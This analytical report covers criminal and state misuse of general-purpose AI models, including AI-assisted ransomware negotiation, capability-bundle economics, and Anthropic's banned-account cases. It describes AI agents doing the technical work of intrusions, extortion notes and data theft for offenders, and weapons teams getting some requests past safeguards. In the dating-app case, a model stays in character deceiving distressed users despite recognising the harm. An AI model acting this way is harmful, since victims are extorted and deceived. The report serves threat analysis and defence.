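FulcrumSec, a group that researchers first noticed in late 2025, steals data and threatens to publish it, without locking any files. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), the group used an AI model during ransom talks to make sense of a victim's very complicated database. The group could then tell the victim in detail what it had stolen and use that to justify the ransom. Other gangs commonly base their demands on public information about a company's finances.

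GuidePoint inferred, rather than observed, that FulcrumSec used the model, because the analysis was more complex than the group's known abilities would suggest and arrived too quickly for people to have done it unaided. The messages were also clearer and more precise than those of most gangs whose members are not native English speakers. This evidence is weaker, because GuidePoint says FulcrumSec may include English speakers.

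Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes how the extortion group FulcrumSec stole data from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and first demanded $25 million. FulcrumSec told the website DataBreaches that it had used a team of AI agents to examine the company's private research models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. These claims come from the extortionist, which would benefit from exaggerating the data's value. Uren says that FulcrumSec has a record of real thefts and negotiations and has sometimes been paid, but does not say that Novo Nordisk paid.

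FulcrumSec used AI to work out how badly off the victim would be without a deal, and to convince the victim of it. This depends more on reading and writing than on skill at trading concessions, so the weaknesses found in the bargaining experiments matter less. In the car-purchase study, a model had information about the buyer's priorities but wasted it by making concessions. A gang can avoid that problem by using the model for analysis and having a person decide what to accept.

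FulcrumSec is probably not the only gang using AI this way. Arete (2026), a firm that helps companies respond to attacks, also reports that groups appeared to use AI more in the first half of the year to find valuable information in stolen data. GuidePoint Security describes another gang, DragonForce, which tells victims that it employs lawyers who understand the victims' legal exposure. GuidePoint thinks this is almost certainly false and that the "lawyer" is a model. The claim only has to sound plausible to help the gang, and a victim under pressure may have trouble telling a model from a lawyer.

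### Skill and volume

Models bargain well in some circumstances. GPT-5 beat trained students at haggling over a price, the experiment that most resembles a dispute over the size of a ransom. When there were several issues to settle, it did only about as well as the students, and other models ignored leverage or gave too much away. There is more consistent evidence that models are cheap, tireless and multilingual, the advantages that Picus and the responders mention most.

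An AI agent that bargains less well than an experienced person may still be good enough for someone with many small negotiations. Suppose an experienced buyer can negotiate 10 supplier contracts a month and saves $60 on each. An agent that saves only $30 on each but handles 50 contracts would save $1,500 a month, compared with the buyer's $600. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a firm buying parts for a defence customer could do the same. A ransomware gang with more victims than negotiators is in a similar position, except that its agents would be making threats. For a single very valuable deal, the better bargainer is worth paying for.

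Extortion may also require less bargaining skill than a sale, because the threat itself gives victims much of their reason to pay. In GuidePoint Security's experience, victims are more willing to pay only when they cannot otherwise recover, for example because the attackers have destroyed their backups. The ransomware group Akira received 39 known payments worth $8.7 million in the first half of 2026, down from 78 worth more than $42 million a year earlier. GuidePoint attributes the fall mainly to Akira lacking a new flaw that would let it break into many companies at once. Another large group, Qilin, received 43 payments, down from 65, although the number of victims it claimed had doubled.

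The figures suggest that what a gang can threaten to do matters more than how well it bargains. They don't show that AI negotiation fails, because GuidePoint does not say whether either group used it. Uren sees FulcrumSec's approach as one response to falling payments, since it tries to get more from each victim. He contrasts it with that of hackers who used AI to break into many organisations but struggled to make money from the access.

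## Why abilities count for more together than apart

Some hackers can break into many organisations but can't get money out of them. A general-purpose model may offer both abilities. A capability bundle is a set of abilities in one system that a user can apply to the same project. For example, a software exporter or an extortion gang could use the same model to program, translate and bargain.

Researchers were worrying about combinations of abilities before the models that now have them existed. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion and acquiring weapons, and expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several of them together. They left open which combinations would be worst. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its whole profile of abilities would be enough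 for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals itself.

A bundle isn't always worth more than its parts, though. That depends on whether the abilities add up, multiply or replace one another.

### Adding, multiplying and replacing

When each ability produces a separate result, their benefits add up. A translation agency that offers French and Spanish earns money from both, and losing its Spanish customers doesn't affect its French ones. Similarly, each extra language gives a fraudster more possible victims.

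When a project needs several abilities, their effects multiply. An online shop, for example, needs a working website and product descriptions that make people want to buy. Better descriptions bring in many more sales if the site is reliable than if it is usually down.

Abilities can replace one another when any one of them is enough. Suppose a salesman can reach a customer by phone or by letter, and each works half the time, independently of the other. If he tries both, he succeeds 75% of the time, so the second method adds 25 percentage points, not 50. If he has time for only one, having the other available adds nothing.

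*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules to estimate the harm from cyberattacks. It divides an attack into steps and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every one. A step may require several techniques at once, or it may offer alternatives, of which the attacker can try all or only one. The paper criticises the common practice of testing a model's abilities one at a time because it ignores these interactions.

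In some work, volume can make up for a lack of skill. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones calls a job "foolproof" if two mediocre workers achieve as much as one excellent worker. Writing bulk fraud messages is probably close to this. A cheap model is useful there even if it can do nothing else, so the concern about combined abilities applies mainly to projects in which poor work on one step reduces the value of the others.

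### An invented project with three steps

Suppose a project succeeds only if three steps all succeed. Their chances of success are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the project's chance is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The table shows the project's chance when help raises the chance of one step, or of all three, to 0.8.

| What improves | Chance of the whole project | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | none |
| Only the step at 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
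| Only the step at 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Only the step at 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| All three steps | 0.512 | 0.482 |

The separate gains add up to 0.158, about a third of the gain from improving everything at once. Someone who tested each kind of help separately and added up the results would therefore badly underestimate a tool that offered all three.

The example also shows that help with one skill favours people who already have the others, while help with every skill favours people who have none. Raising the step at 0.5 to 0.8 always multiplies the chance of success by 1.6. For a beginner with the original chances, that adds only 0.018. For an expert who already manages the other two steps at 0.8, it raises the chance from 0.32 to 0.512, a gain of 0.192, which is more than ten times as much. A tool that raises every step to 0.8 adds 0.482 for the beginner and still only 0.192 for the expert.

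These figures apply when the steps are independent, the person tries each step once and nobody defends against the project. Real projects often meet none of these conditions.

If one model carries out every step, a single misunderstanding could ruin them all. In the extreme case, the steps succeed and fail together as far as their individual chances allow, and the project is as likely to succeed as its hardest step. Its chance of success then starts at 0.2 instead of 0.03, and improving all three steps raises it to 0.8, a fourfold increase instead of a seventeenfold one. Improving only the hardest step would raise it to 0.3, and improving only one of the others would not change it.

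Defenders can reduce the gain too. Suppose the first step sets off an alarm, and the defenders' response cuts each later step's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. The improved project then has a 0.128 chance of success, a quarter of the figure without defenders but still four times the original.

Repeated attempts, by contrast, make skill at a single step matter less. A step with a chance of 0.2 succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so someone who can easily retry it has little need for more skill. Programmers can often retry, but negotiators usually can't because the other side remembers the last attempt. Murray and colleagues note a related problem in their own calculations, which treat each step as a plain success or failure. In practice, an intruder may steal only some of the files, or find a step easier the second time because the same method works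 again.

### Kremer's O-ring theory

Economists have studied production of this kind for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because one kind malfunctioned in the cold. He wrote the expected output of a firm as

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

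Here n is the number of tasks, and each q is a worker's skill, measured as the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. k is the amount of capital, and α sets how strongly it affects output. Like the invented example, the equation assumes that mistakes are independent.

Because the skills multiply, small differences between workers matter. In a process with ten tasks, workers who each preserve 95% of the value deliver about 60% of it, while workers who each preserve 99% deliver about 90%. Kremer also assumed that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one within a single run of the process, although a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes.

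As a result, skilled people end up working together. A firm whose workers rarely make mistakes gains the most from another worker like them, so it will pay the most. When work is done in stages, the best workers also end up doing the last ones, because a late mistake destroys everything the earlier stages put into the product. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants but painted the face and hands himself. Ransomware gangs that start with a chatbot and then hand over to a person seem to divide work similarly.

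### An invented workshop with one slow stage

Multiplication describes the chance that one project succeeds. A group that works on many projects also has to consider how many it can finish.

If a workshop has three stages that can handle 10, 4 and 6 items a week, it finishes 4 items a week, because every item has to pass through the slowest stage. Doubling the first stage's capacity to 20 leaves output at 4 and only makes the pile waiting for the second stage grow faster. Tripling the second stage's capacity to 12 raises output to 6, because the third stage is then the slowest.

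In what economists call Leontief production, a firm has to complete every required task to produce a unit of output (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). A model with one outstanding ability may therefore have no effect on a group's output, while a model with several moderate abilities could raise it a good deal.

The workshop figures assume that nobody can skip a stage and that workers cannot move between stages. If workers can move, speeding up a fast stage helps because it frees them for the slow one. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds this into a version of Kremer's theory in which each worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. The benefit of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has automated, and the remaining bottleneck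 tasks become more valuable. A person working alone also has limited hours, so a model that only writes code could still give them more time to find buyers or answer victims.

### From teams to individuals

The case for treating bundles as a special danger has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious misuse usually takes several different skills.
2. Until recently, an offender who lacked some of them needed a team.
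3. One model now has many of these skills to a useful standard.
4. A small group or a single person can therefore attempt projects that used to need a team.

The claims about skills and teams have reasonable support, at least for advanced cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) write that the cost of finding unknown flaws, developing exploits for them and deceiving people convincingly used to restrict complex attacks to well-resourced groups. They think AI matters most where it lowers the cost of bottlenecks, the stages that present the attacker with significant hurdles. Much ordinary crime is simpler, and a crude mass fraud may need neither a good programmer nor a good negotiator.

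Whether one model has the necessary skills depends on the project. The best models can take over a simulated company network from inside and match coached debaters in text conversations, but their bargaining is uneven, and they cannot obtain explosives or carry cash. The conclusion also applies only to what people can attempt. If the organiser still almost always fails at one step, improving the others makes little difference.

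Murray and colleagues provide a rough test. They estimated the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by combining the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the harm from each success. In seven of the nine, the estimate was higher with the best AI of 2025 than without AI. All four factors contributed across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. The three-step example would produce this mixed pattern if models improved different steps for different attackers, though other explanations are possible.

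These figures are estimates by experts, and by language models playing experts, not observations of real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They had no suitable test of how well models deceive people, so they used scores on hacking tests to estimate the effect on steps that involve deception. If those scores are a poor guide to deception, the calculation is least reliable where an attack needs more than technical skill.

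### Where ransomware gangs get stuck

Ransomware is a useful case for finding the slowest step, because a gang has to break in, steal or lock data, bargain and collect. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, argues that access to victims does not limit the business, so public concern, which is mostly about models that break in, is misplaced. Security is so poor worldwide that the supply of possible victims is "effectively unlimited". When the Cl0p gang used one software flaw to take data relating to more than a thousand victims, there were signs that it struggled to manage so many.

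RUSI traces ransomware's growth in the late 2010s mainly to changes in how criminals ran the business. Gangs began targeting organisations, which could pay more than individuals. They divided the work among specialists, collected payment in cryptocurrency and built brands that victims would trust to keep a bargain. Many elements of the software had been in use for nearly a decade. RUSI also argues that criminals tend to innovate when profits fall and otherwise keep doing what works.

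RUSI thinks gangs are more likely to use AI after the break-in. They routinely copy whole databases that they lack the staff, expertise or English to read, and the valuable documents are mixed in with worthless ones. A model can help gangs find the valuable documents and use them to pressure the victim, as FulcrumSec appears to have done. It could also help them sell the data afterwards. RUSI found limited evidence that either use was widespread.

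Events in late 2026 gave some support to the idea that gangs are short of capacity after they break in. Guy Segal, who runs the security company Sygnia, described an American firm that tried to pay a ransomware gang and was told, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently" (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

This is a single executive's anecdote, and the victim had already agreed to pay, so the gang lacked the capacity to complete the deal, not necessarily the capacity to negotiate. But bargaining takes up the same people's time, and a gang too busy to accept a payment is probably too busy to negotiate well. Qilin's known payments also fit this explanation, since they fell while its claimed victims doubled. The bottleneck seems to have moved to the work that follows a break-in, and bargaining is an important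 part of that work.

If a ransomware gang already has more victims than its members can deal with, a model that could only write code would add to the backlog, while one that could also read the stolen files, answer victims and keep track of deadlines might reduce it. This is the strongest reason to think that the combination of coding and bargaining matters for ransomware.

A bottleneck in collecting money doesn't limit the damage, however, because a company whose files have been stolen or locked is in trouble whether or not the gang demands payment. RUSI thought that flaws found with AI were unlikely to significantly change how many organisations fall victim. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to, insure against or otherwise deal with breaches, and most reported dramatic increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with RUSI's expectation,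 although Sophos and Huntress reported no change from the year before, and Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no rise in severe ones.

Defenders have bottlenecks as well. On 29 October, a surge in attacks led Sygnia to turn away as many victims as it had from January to June. Defenders made the later steps harder in the three-step example, but those steps could become easier when victims are left without expert help.

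### Hiring skills or using narrow tools

Criminals could get other people's skills long before they had general-purpose models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a market in which some groups sell access to networks they have already entered, others rent out infected computers, and most offenders use ready-made programs, templates and fraud scripts. If skills are for hire, a single model that has all of them may add little. Shevlane and colleagues had already pointed out that a user can supply a missing ability personally, or get it from paid workers or another AI system. Several narrow AI tools could therefore also replace a single general-purpose model, with one to translate, one to write code and one to bargain.

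Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, a criminal can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI agents that runs a whole scheme with little human work. In the other, offenders adopt AI piecemeal and their business stays much the same. To see which was closer to reality, they used more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years up to mid-2026. They found elements of both, but little disruption. AI was most useful in schemes that were already highly automated and earned little from each attempt, such as spam websites and some romance scams. It mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners found it less useful than ready-made programs. In their view, the need for coding had never limited these businesses.

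From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for coding. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. AI had helped them with the coding, but another part of the work was holding them back.

This is the best evidence against the bundle argument, though it comes from forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or larger threat actors, and that people may keep a profitable method to themselves. They think a breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and services. That seems plausible for a method many people use, but less so for one gang's way of analysing stolen data.

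People who think bundles of abilities matter can reply that hiring specialists is possible but has drawbacks that a model avoids. These include paying fees and coordinating the work, since someone has to explain the job to each specialist and pass on the results. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how lawful firms weigh such drawbacks against the benefits of specialisation. When AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row, a firm may do best to give it even a step that a person would do better, because handing that step to a person would break the chain. The same reasoning favours one agent over several narrow tools that a person has to connect. A specialised tool may still be the better choice when it is much better at its job, as bargaining programs were in the simulated freight market.

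If Kremer's theory is right, a beginner will also struggle to hire the best specialists, because they earn the most when they work with other skilled people. An AI company charges a beginner and an expert the same subscription. This argument applies less to ready-made criminal services, whose sellers also deal with beginners, than to skills that nobody sells in standard form, such as reading a drug company's research files well enough to know what a rival would pay for them.

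Trust is also hard to establish, because a criminal whose supplier cheats him can't go to court. *The Group Element of Cybercrime* (2019) explains that buyers have to rely on a marketplace to protect their anonymity and deliver what it advertises. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) describes a comparison of more than 20 forums, in which sellers of the most damaging services tended to choose forums that vetted vendors or separated groups of members. The administrators of those forums also did no business on them. Using a model instead of a human supplier avoids the risk of being cheated by that supplier, but a criminal can still be cheated when buying access to the model. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams in which people pretended to resell access to Claude.

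Working with accomplices also risks exposure, because any of them might talk to the police and any message to them might leak. RUSI's account of how the BlackBasta gang used ChatGPT, for fairly mundane tasks such as writing lures and fixing code, draws on the gang's own leaked chats. Someone who works alone with a model has no messages to partners that could leak, but the company that runs the model can see the requests, and Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to watch offenders. Running an open-weight model on the offender's own computer avoids this monitoring too, provided the model is good enough at whichever step is holding the project back.

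## Criminal use on record

Much of the detailed public evidence about criminals using general-purpose models comes from Anthropic, which has described some of the people it banned. Its cases include a lone extortionist, North Koreans in remote jobs, several groups of data thieves, and a company that ran fake dating apps. These four differ in how much of the work the model did and how many people the offenders still needed.

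### One extortionist, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data and extort the victims by threatening to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

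The model did most of the technical work. It looked for poorly protected organisations, helped the criminal get into their networks, wrote malicious software, and copied and sorted the data. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Each ransom note included exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of two or three days. The model also set out other ways to profit from each victim, such as selling the data or extorting the people named in it.

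This case fits the idea of a capability bundle better than the other three. The same system broke in and wrote the threats, which were more convincing because it had read the victim's files. It did less of the negotiating, since Anthropic describes it preparing demands and advising on terms but not bargaining with victims who replied. The criminal set the goal, wrote standing instructions about preferred methods and presumably handled any payments.

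OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the model had been "executing the operation end-to-end". He said one "sophisticated actor" could now do what had previously taken perhaps a team. This criminal knew enough to give the model detailed guidance, so the case is evidence that a skilled offender needs fewer helpers, and weaker evidence that an unskilled one can manage alone.

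Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

### North Koreans in remote jobs

North Korea has for years placed workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false pretences, to evade sanctions and earn money for the regime. In the same report, Anthropic describes workers who used Claude to get and keep such jobs. Their wages were meant to help fund the country's weapons programmes.

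The workers used the model mainly for programming. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, and other programming 26%. They also relied on it for professional communication, which helped them pass as competent colleagues. People still had to hold the jobs, deal with employers and get the wages to the regime.

Operators used to need extensive technical training for this work. Anthropic thinks the workers it found could not do basic technical tasks without AI. It inferred this from their requests, but many honest programmers also use a model to write most of their code. If Anthropic is right, the scheme is no longer limited by how many people the regime can train, and the regime could place many more workers.

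Most of the requests were harmless in themselves. Anthropic found many of the accounts by following up public reporting on the scheme and exchanging information with partners, which suggests that it would have learned little from the coding requests alone.

### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned several groups of suspected affiliates. Each had its own tools, but they worked in much the same way. They obtained login details or digital access keys, then had AI agents copy whatever data those opened up. The victims included:

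- a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, which the thieves put on a public website to press for a ransom
- a software provider through which the thieves took data belonging to about 200 of its customers
- another software provider, whose breach exposed data from thousands of organisations
- an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records
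- an energy company, where the thieves claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes

After breaching the first software provider, the thieves collected access keys for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, they used a single stolen key to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The groups used the model mainly for coding. Operators often gave an agent a general goal and let it examine the system, write programs and run them until it had the data. Many operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. The groups also deceived employees by phone and email and made extortion demands, but Anthropic says much less about whether the model helped with either.

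The speed is striking, but Anthropic gives no comparable times from before the groups had AI. It says that criminals were already stealing and reselling data in this way, and that AI has increased the scale and severity. Some of the scale comes from thousands of organisations keeping data with one supplier, because a single breach can then expose all of them, with or without AI.

Some operators were careless even when using the model. One French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen card details at a web address imitating the French national police, and left the address of one of their own servers exposed. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, after breaking into both and extorting them.

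The groups also stole access to AI. One attacker used a victim's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says a stolen account can be resold, gives the thief free computing power and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's. Demand for such accounts seems to be growing. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google found that their prices had more than doubled in 2026.

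Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the groups and contacted victims and the authorities. It doesn't say how much the thieves made.

### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at American users. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more, so the studio made money when they wanted to keep talking.

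Claude helped build the apps and also played the personas, which sent roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480 a day, so it would take about 350 people, working every day, to match that volume.

The studio recruited paid workers to do things the model couldn't. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which convinced users that the other profiles were real too. When these workers chatted with users, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. A third model produced the profile pictures.

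At first glance, this supports the bundle idea. To make money, the studio needed both engaging conversation and apps that could charge for it. Using one model for both was probably cheaper and simpler.

But the studio didn't need one model for both programming and conversation. It was already combining models from several companies, so it could have used a different one for each. It could also have hired programmers, since it was a business with employees. Finding people to handle conversation on this scale would have been much harder, though another company's model might have done it. The apps set the prices, so the scheme had little need for negotiation.

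The case therefore supports a weaker version of the argument. The abilities were more useful together, but they didn't all have to come from the same system. The case also shows a problem with judging a model by what it can do alone. A tester would have concluded that Claude couldn't run this scam unaided because it couldn't appear on a video call, but that limitation hardly mattered once the scammers had a few paid workers.

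A similar case from 2025 was smaller in scope. Someone set up a bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers, who ran their own schemes, whereas the studio controlled the apps, the personas and the payments.

Individual conversations looked like ordinary role-play because neither the payments nor the wider deception was visible in them. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies, Apple and Google. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent.

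### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity using a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
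|---|---|
| Developing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

The top figure, which others have described as "offensive tooling", covers 560 accounts. The category includes custom scripts and programs for managing large numbers of accounts automatically, as well as viruses. The percentages are shares of accounts, not attacks, so they don't mean that AI played a part in two-thirds of cybercrime.

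Most of these people used the model to prepare. Only 54 accounts were used to move around inside a network, the kind of live work that the extortionist and the data thieves gave to their agents. The famous cases were therefore not typical of that year, though they may better indicate what comes next. In the second half of the period, offenders asked less often for help building tools and more often for help finding user accounts and extracting data.

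Help with phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other access) also fell, by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that criminals have moved on to more significant uses. It could also mean that they were writing their emails with other models, or that Anthropic finds it harder to spot a deceptive email than malicious code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

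The paper takes the rise as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier. The rise is weaker evidence that harm has grown, because an account can score highly for working malware that nobody has used, and the paper says the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail, so it can't show how many offenders there are.

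Google has a wider view, because its analysts draw on investigations at victims' organisations as well as misuse of its own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that threat actors are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously. According to CyberInsider, the previous edition described a criminal who built and launched a large operation to steal login details in under six hours. The National CIO Review summarises Google's findings as showing that the advantage so far is efficiency, since more automation leaves the operator less to do. This fits the NCSC's report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks that exploited no new weaknesses.

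### Where the 84% figure comes from

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gave wide publicity to a much larger number. The number comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey by a company that sells security products. According to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026), the respondents were 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

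"Linked" is a loose term here, since Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. These figures add up to 84%, although Semperis doesn't say that it calculated the total this way. If it did, more than half of the 84% refers to attacks on the victims' AI rather than to criminals using a model to help them.

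The figure is also a share of surveyed victims, according to CBS News, although the CBS headline refers to attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. And victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, since a skilled person could have produced a fluent email or a fast attack without AI.

In another survey of victims, by the security company Proofpoint, about 65% thought AI had made the attack on them more effective, though they had no way to compare it with the same attack without AI (Palmer, July 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead up to it (Greenberg, *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*).

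### Faster crimes, but no measured rise in losses

In both the cases and the broader studies, people are using AI to commit familiar crimes faster and with less labour. Extortion, employment fraud, data theft and fake dating profiles all existed before these models. The security company Securin analysed 117 ransomware groups and found that AI sped up their work without fully automating it, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*.

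None of these sources measures how much AI has added to victims' total losses. To do that, researchers would need to know how many crimes took place, what each one cost and what would have happened without AI. Surveys of victims can help only with the cost. In Semperis' surveys, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median demand and payment had both fallen.

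However, the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, rose from $1.53 million to $1.7 million, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026). AI may have contributed by letting intruders do more damage before anyone noticed them. But the average includes lost revenue and the price of replacement equipment, both of which can rise for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

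The data on how attackers get in don't settle the matter either. If AI were driving ransomware mainly by finding and exploiting software flaws, those flaws should account for a growing share of attacks. Sophos found that their share had fallen by 14 percentage points to 18%, while malicious emails and phishing together caused half. Yet Verizon figures cited by Mishcon de Reya show exploited flaws rising from 20% to 31% of all breaches. Sophos and Verizon studied different groups of victims, and neither separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

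Some of the harm comes from methods that don't need AI. In the Semperis survey, 57% of respondents reported threatening texts, letters or packages, and 19% reported physical intrusions by attackers. Pogorelec reports that attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of the organisations. A quarter of respondents said that employees or their families had needed medical or psychological treatment because of threats, a harm that ransom and recovery figures don't measure.

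## Military and state use on record

Governments and armed forces use general-purpose models for much the same tasks as criminals do: writing software and documents, and sorting through stolen or public information. But they want a weapon, a rival's secrets or a file on every phone owner in a country, and seldom need to make money from what they get.

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons work by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. A model provider can see some of this work while the weapons are still being designed. In September 2026, Anthropic published the fullest record of such work from a provider, covering activity it had disrupted since December 2025.

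| Case | What the model mainly did | Furthest result reported | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons, Yemen | Wrote guidance software | One test launch, which apparently failed | A cell in the north of the country |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Wrote control software | Simulations, and code on real circuit boards | Freelancers, not a state body |
| Air-defence suppression, China | Wrote planning software | Twelve versions of the program | A military-industrial researcher |
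| Anti-torpedo system, China | Drafted a proposal and a specification | A proposal of more than 200 pages | Someone linked to a defence manufacturer |
| Purchasing, Moscow | Found suppliers and wrote to them | Requests for quotes and an order the buyer said had shipped | A purchasing manager at a design bureau |
| Espionage, mainly against Ukraine | Ran and maintained most of the operation | Stolen email from at least eight organisations | A group consistent with Russian state espionage |
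| Study of US naval forces, Iran | Collected and organised public information | Handbooks for choosing targets | An Iran-linked user |
| Phone surveillance, Mali | Designed and wrote the software | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards | A consultant to state intelligence |

The last column is the least certain. Anthropic infers who users are from account data, language and what they type.

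### Software for weapons

The team in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 km, and another missile in several variants. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

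The team test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team ever produced a usable weapon. The failed launch is weak evidence that the model's code was poor, since rockets can fail for many other reasons and Anthropic saw little of the wider programme. The company doesn't name an organisation. A connection to the Houthi movement is plausible because it controls most of northern Yemen, but it hasn't been established.

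The Russia-based developers set out to build a swarm of small attack drones. They designed the software so that the drones could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as the demonstration target.

Anthropic describes simulations and code on circuit boards and doesn't report a flight, although Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, refers to the company's discovery of "Russian drones", which suggests finished aircraft. In Anthropic's own simulated tests, models could often steer a drone into a parked car but almost never into a vehicle that hid or dodged, so the developers may have been attempting much more than their software could do.

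Anthropic thinks they were freelancers with ties to a regional university who did both civilian and military work. Eight of their nine accounts handled only ordinary jobs. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Freelancers looking for clients have a reason to exaggerate such backing.

A researcher in China had Claude write a program to plan how to disable an opponent's air defences. The program ranked radars, missile batteries and command posts as targets and planned which jamming aircraft to assign to them over several days. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

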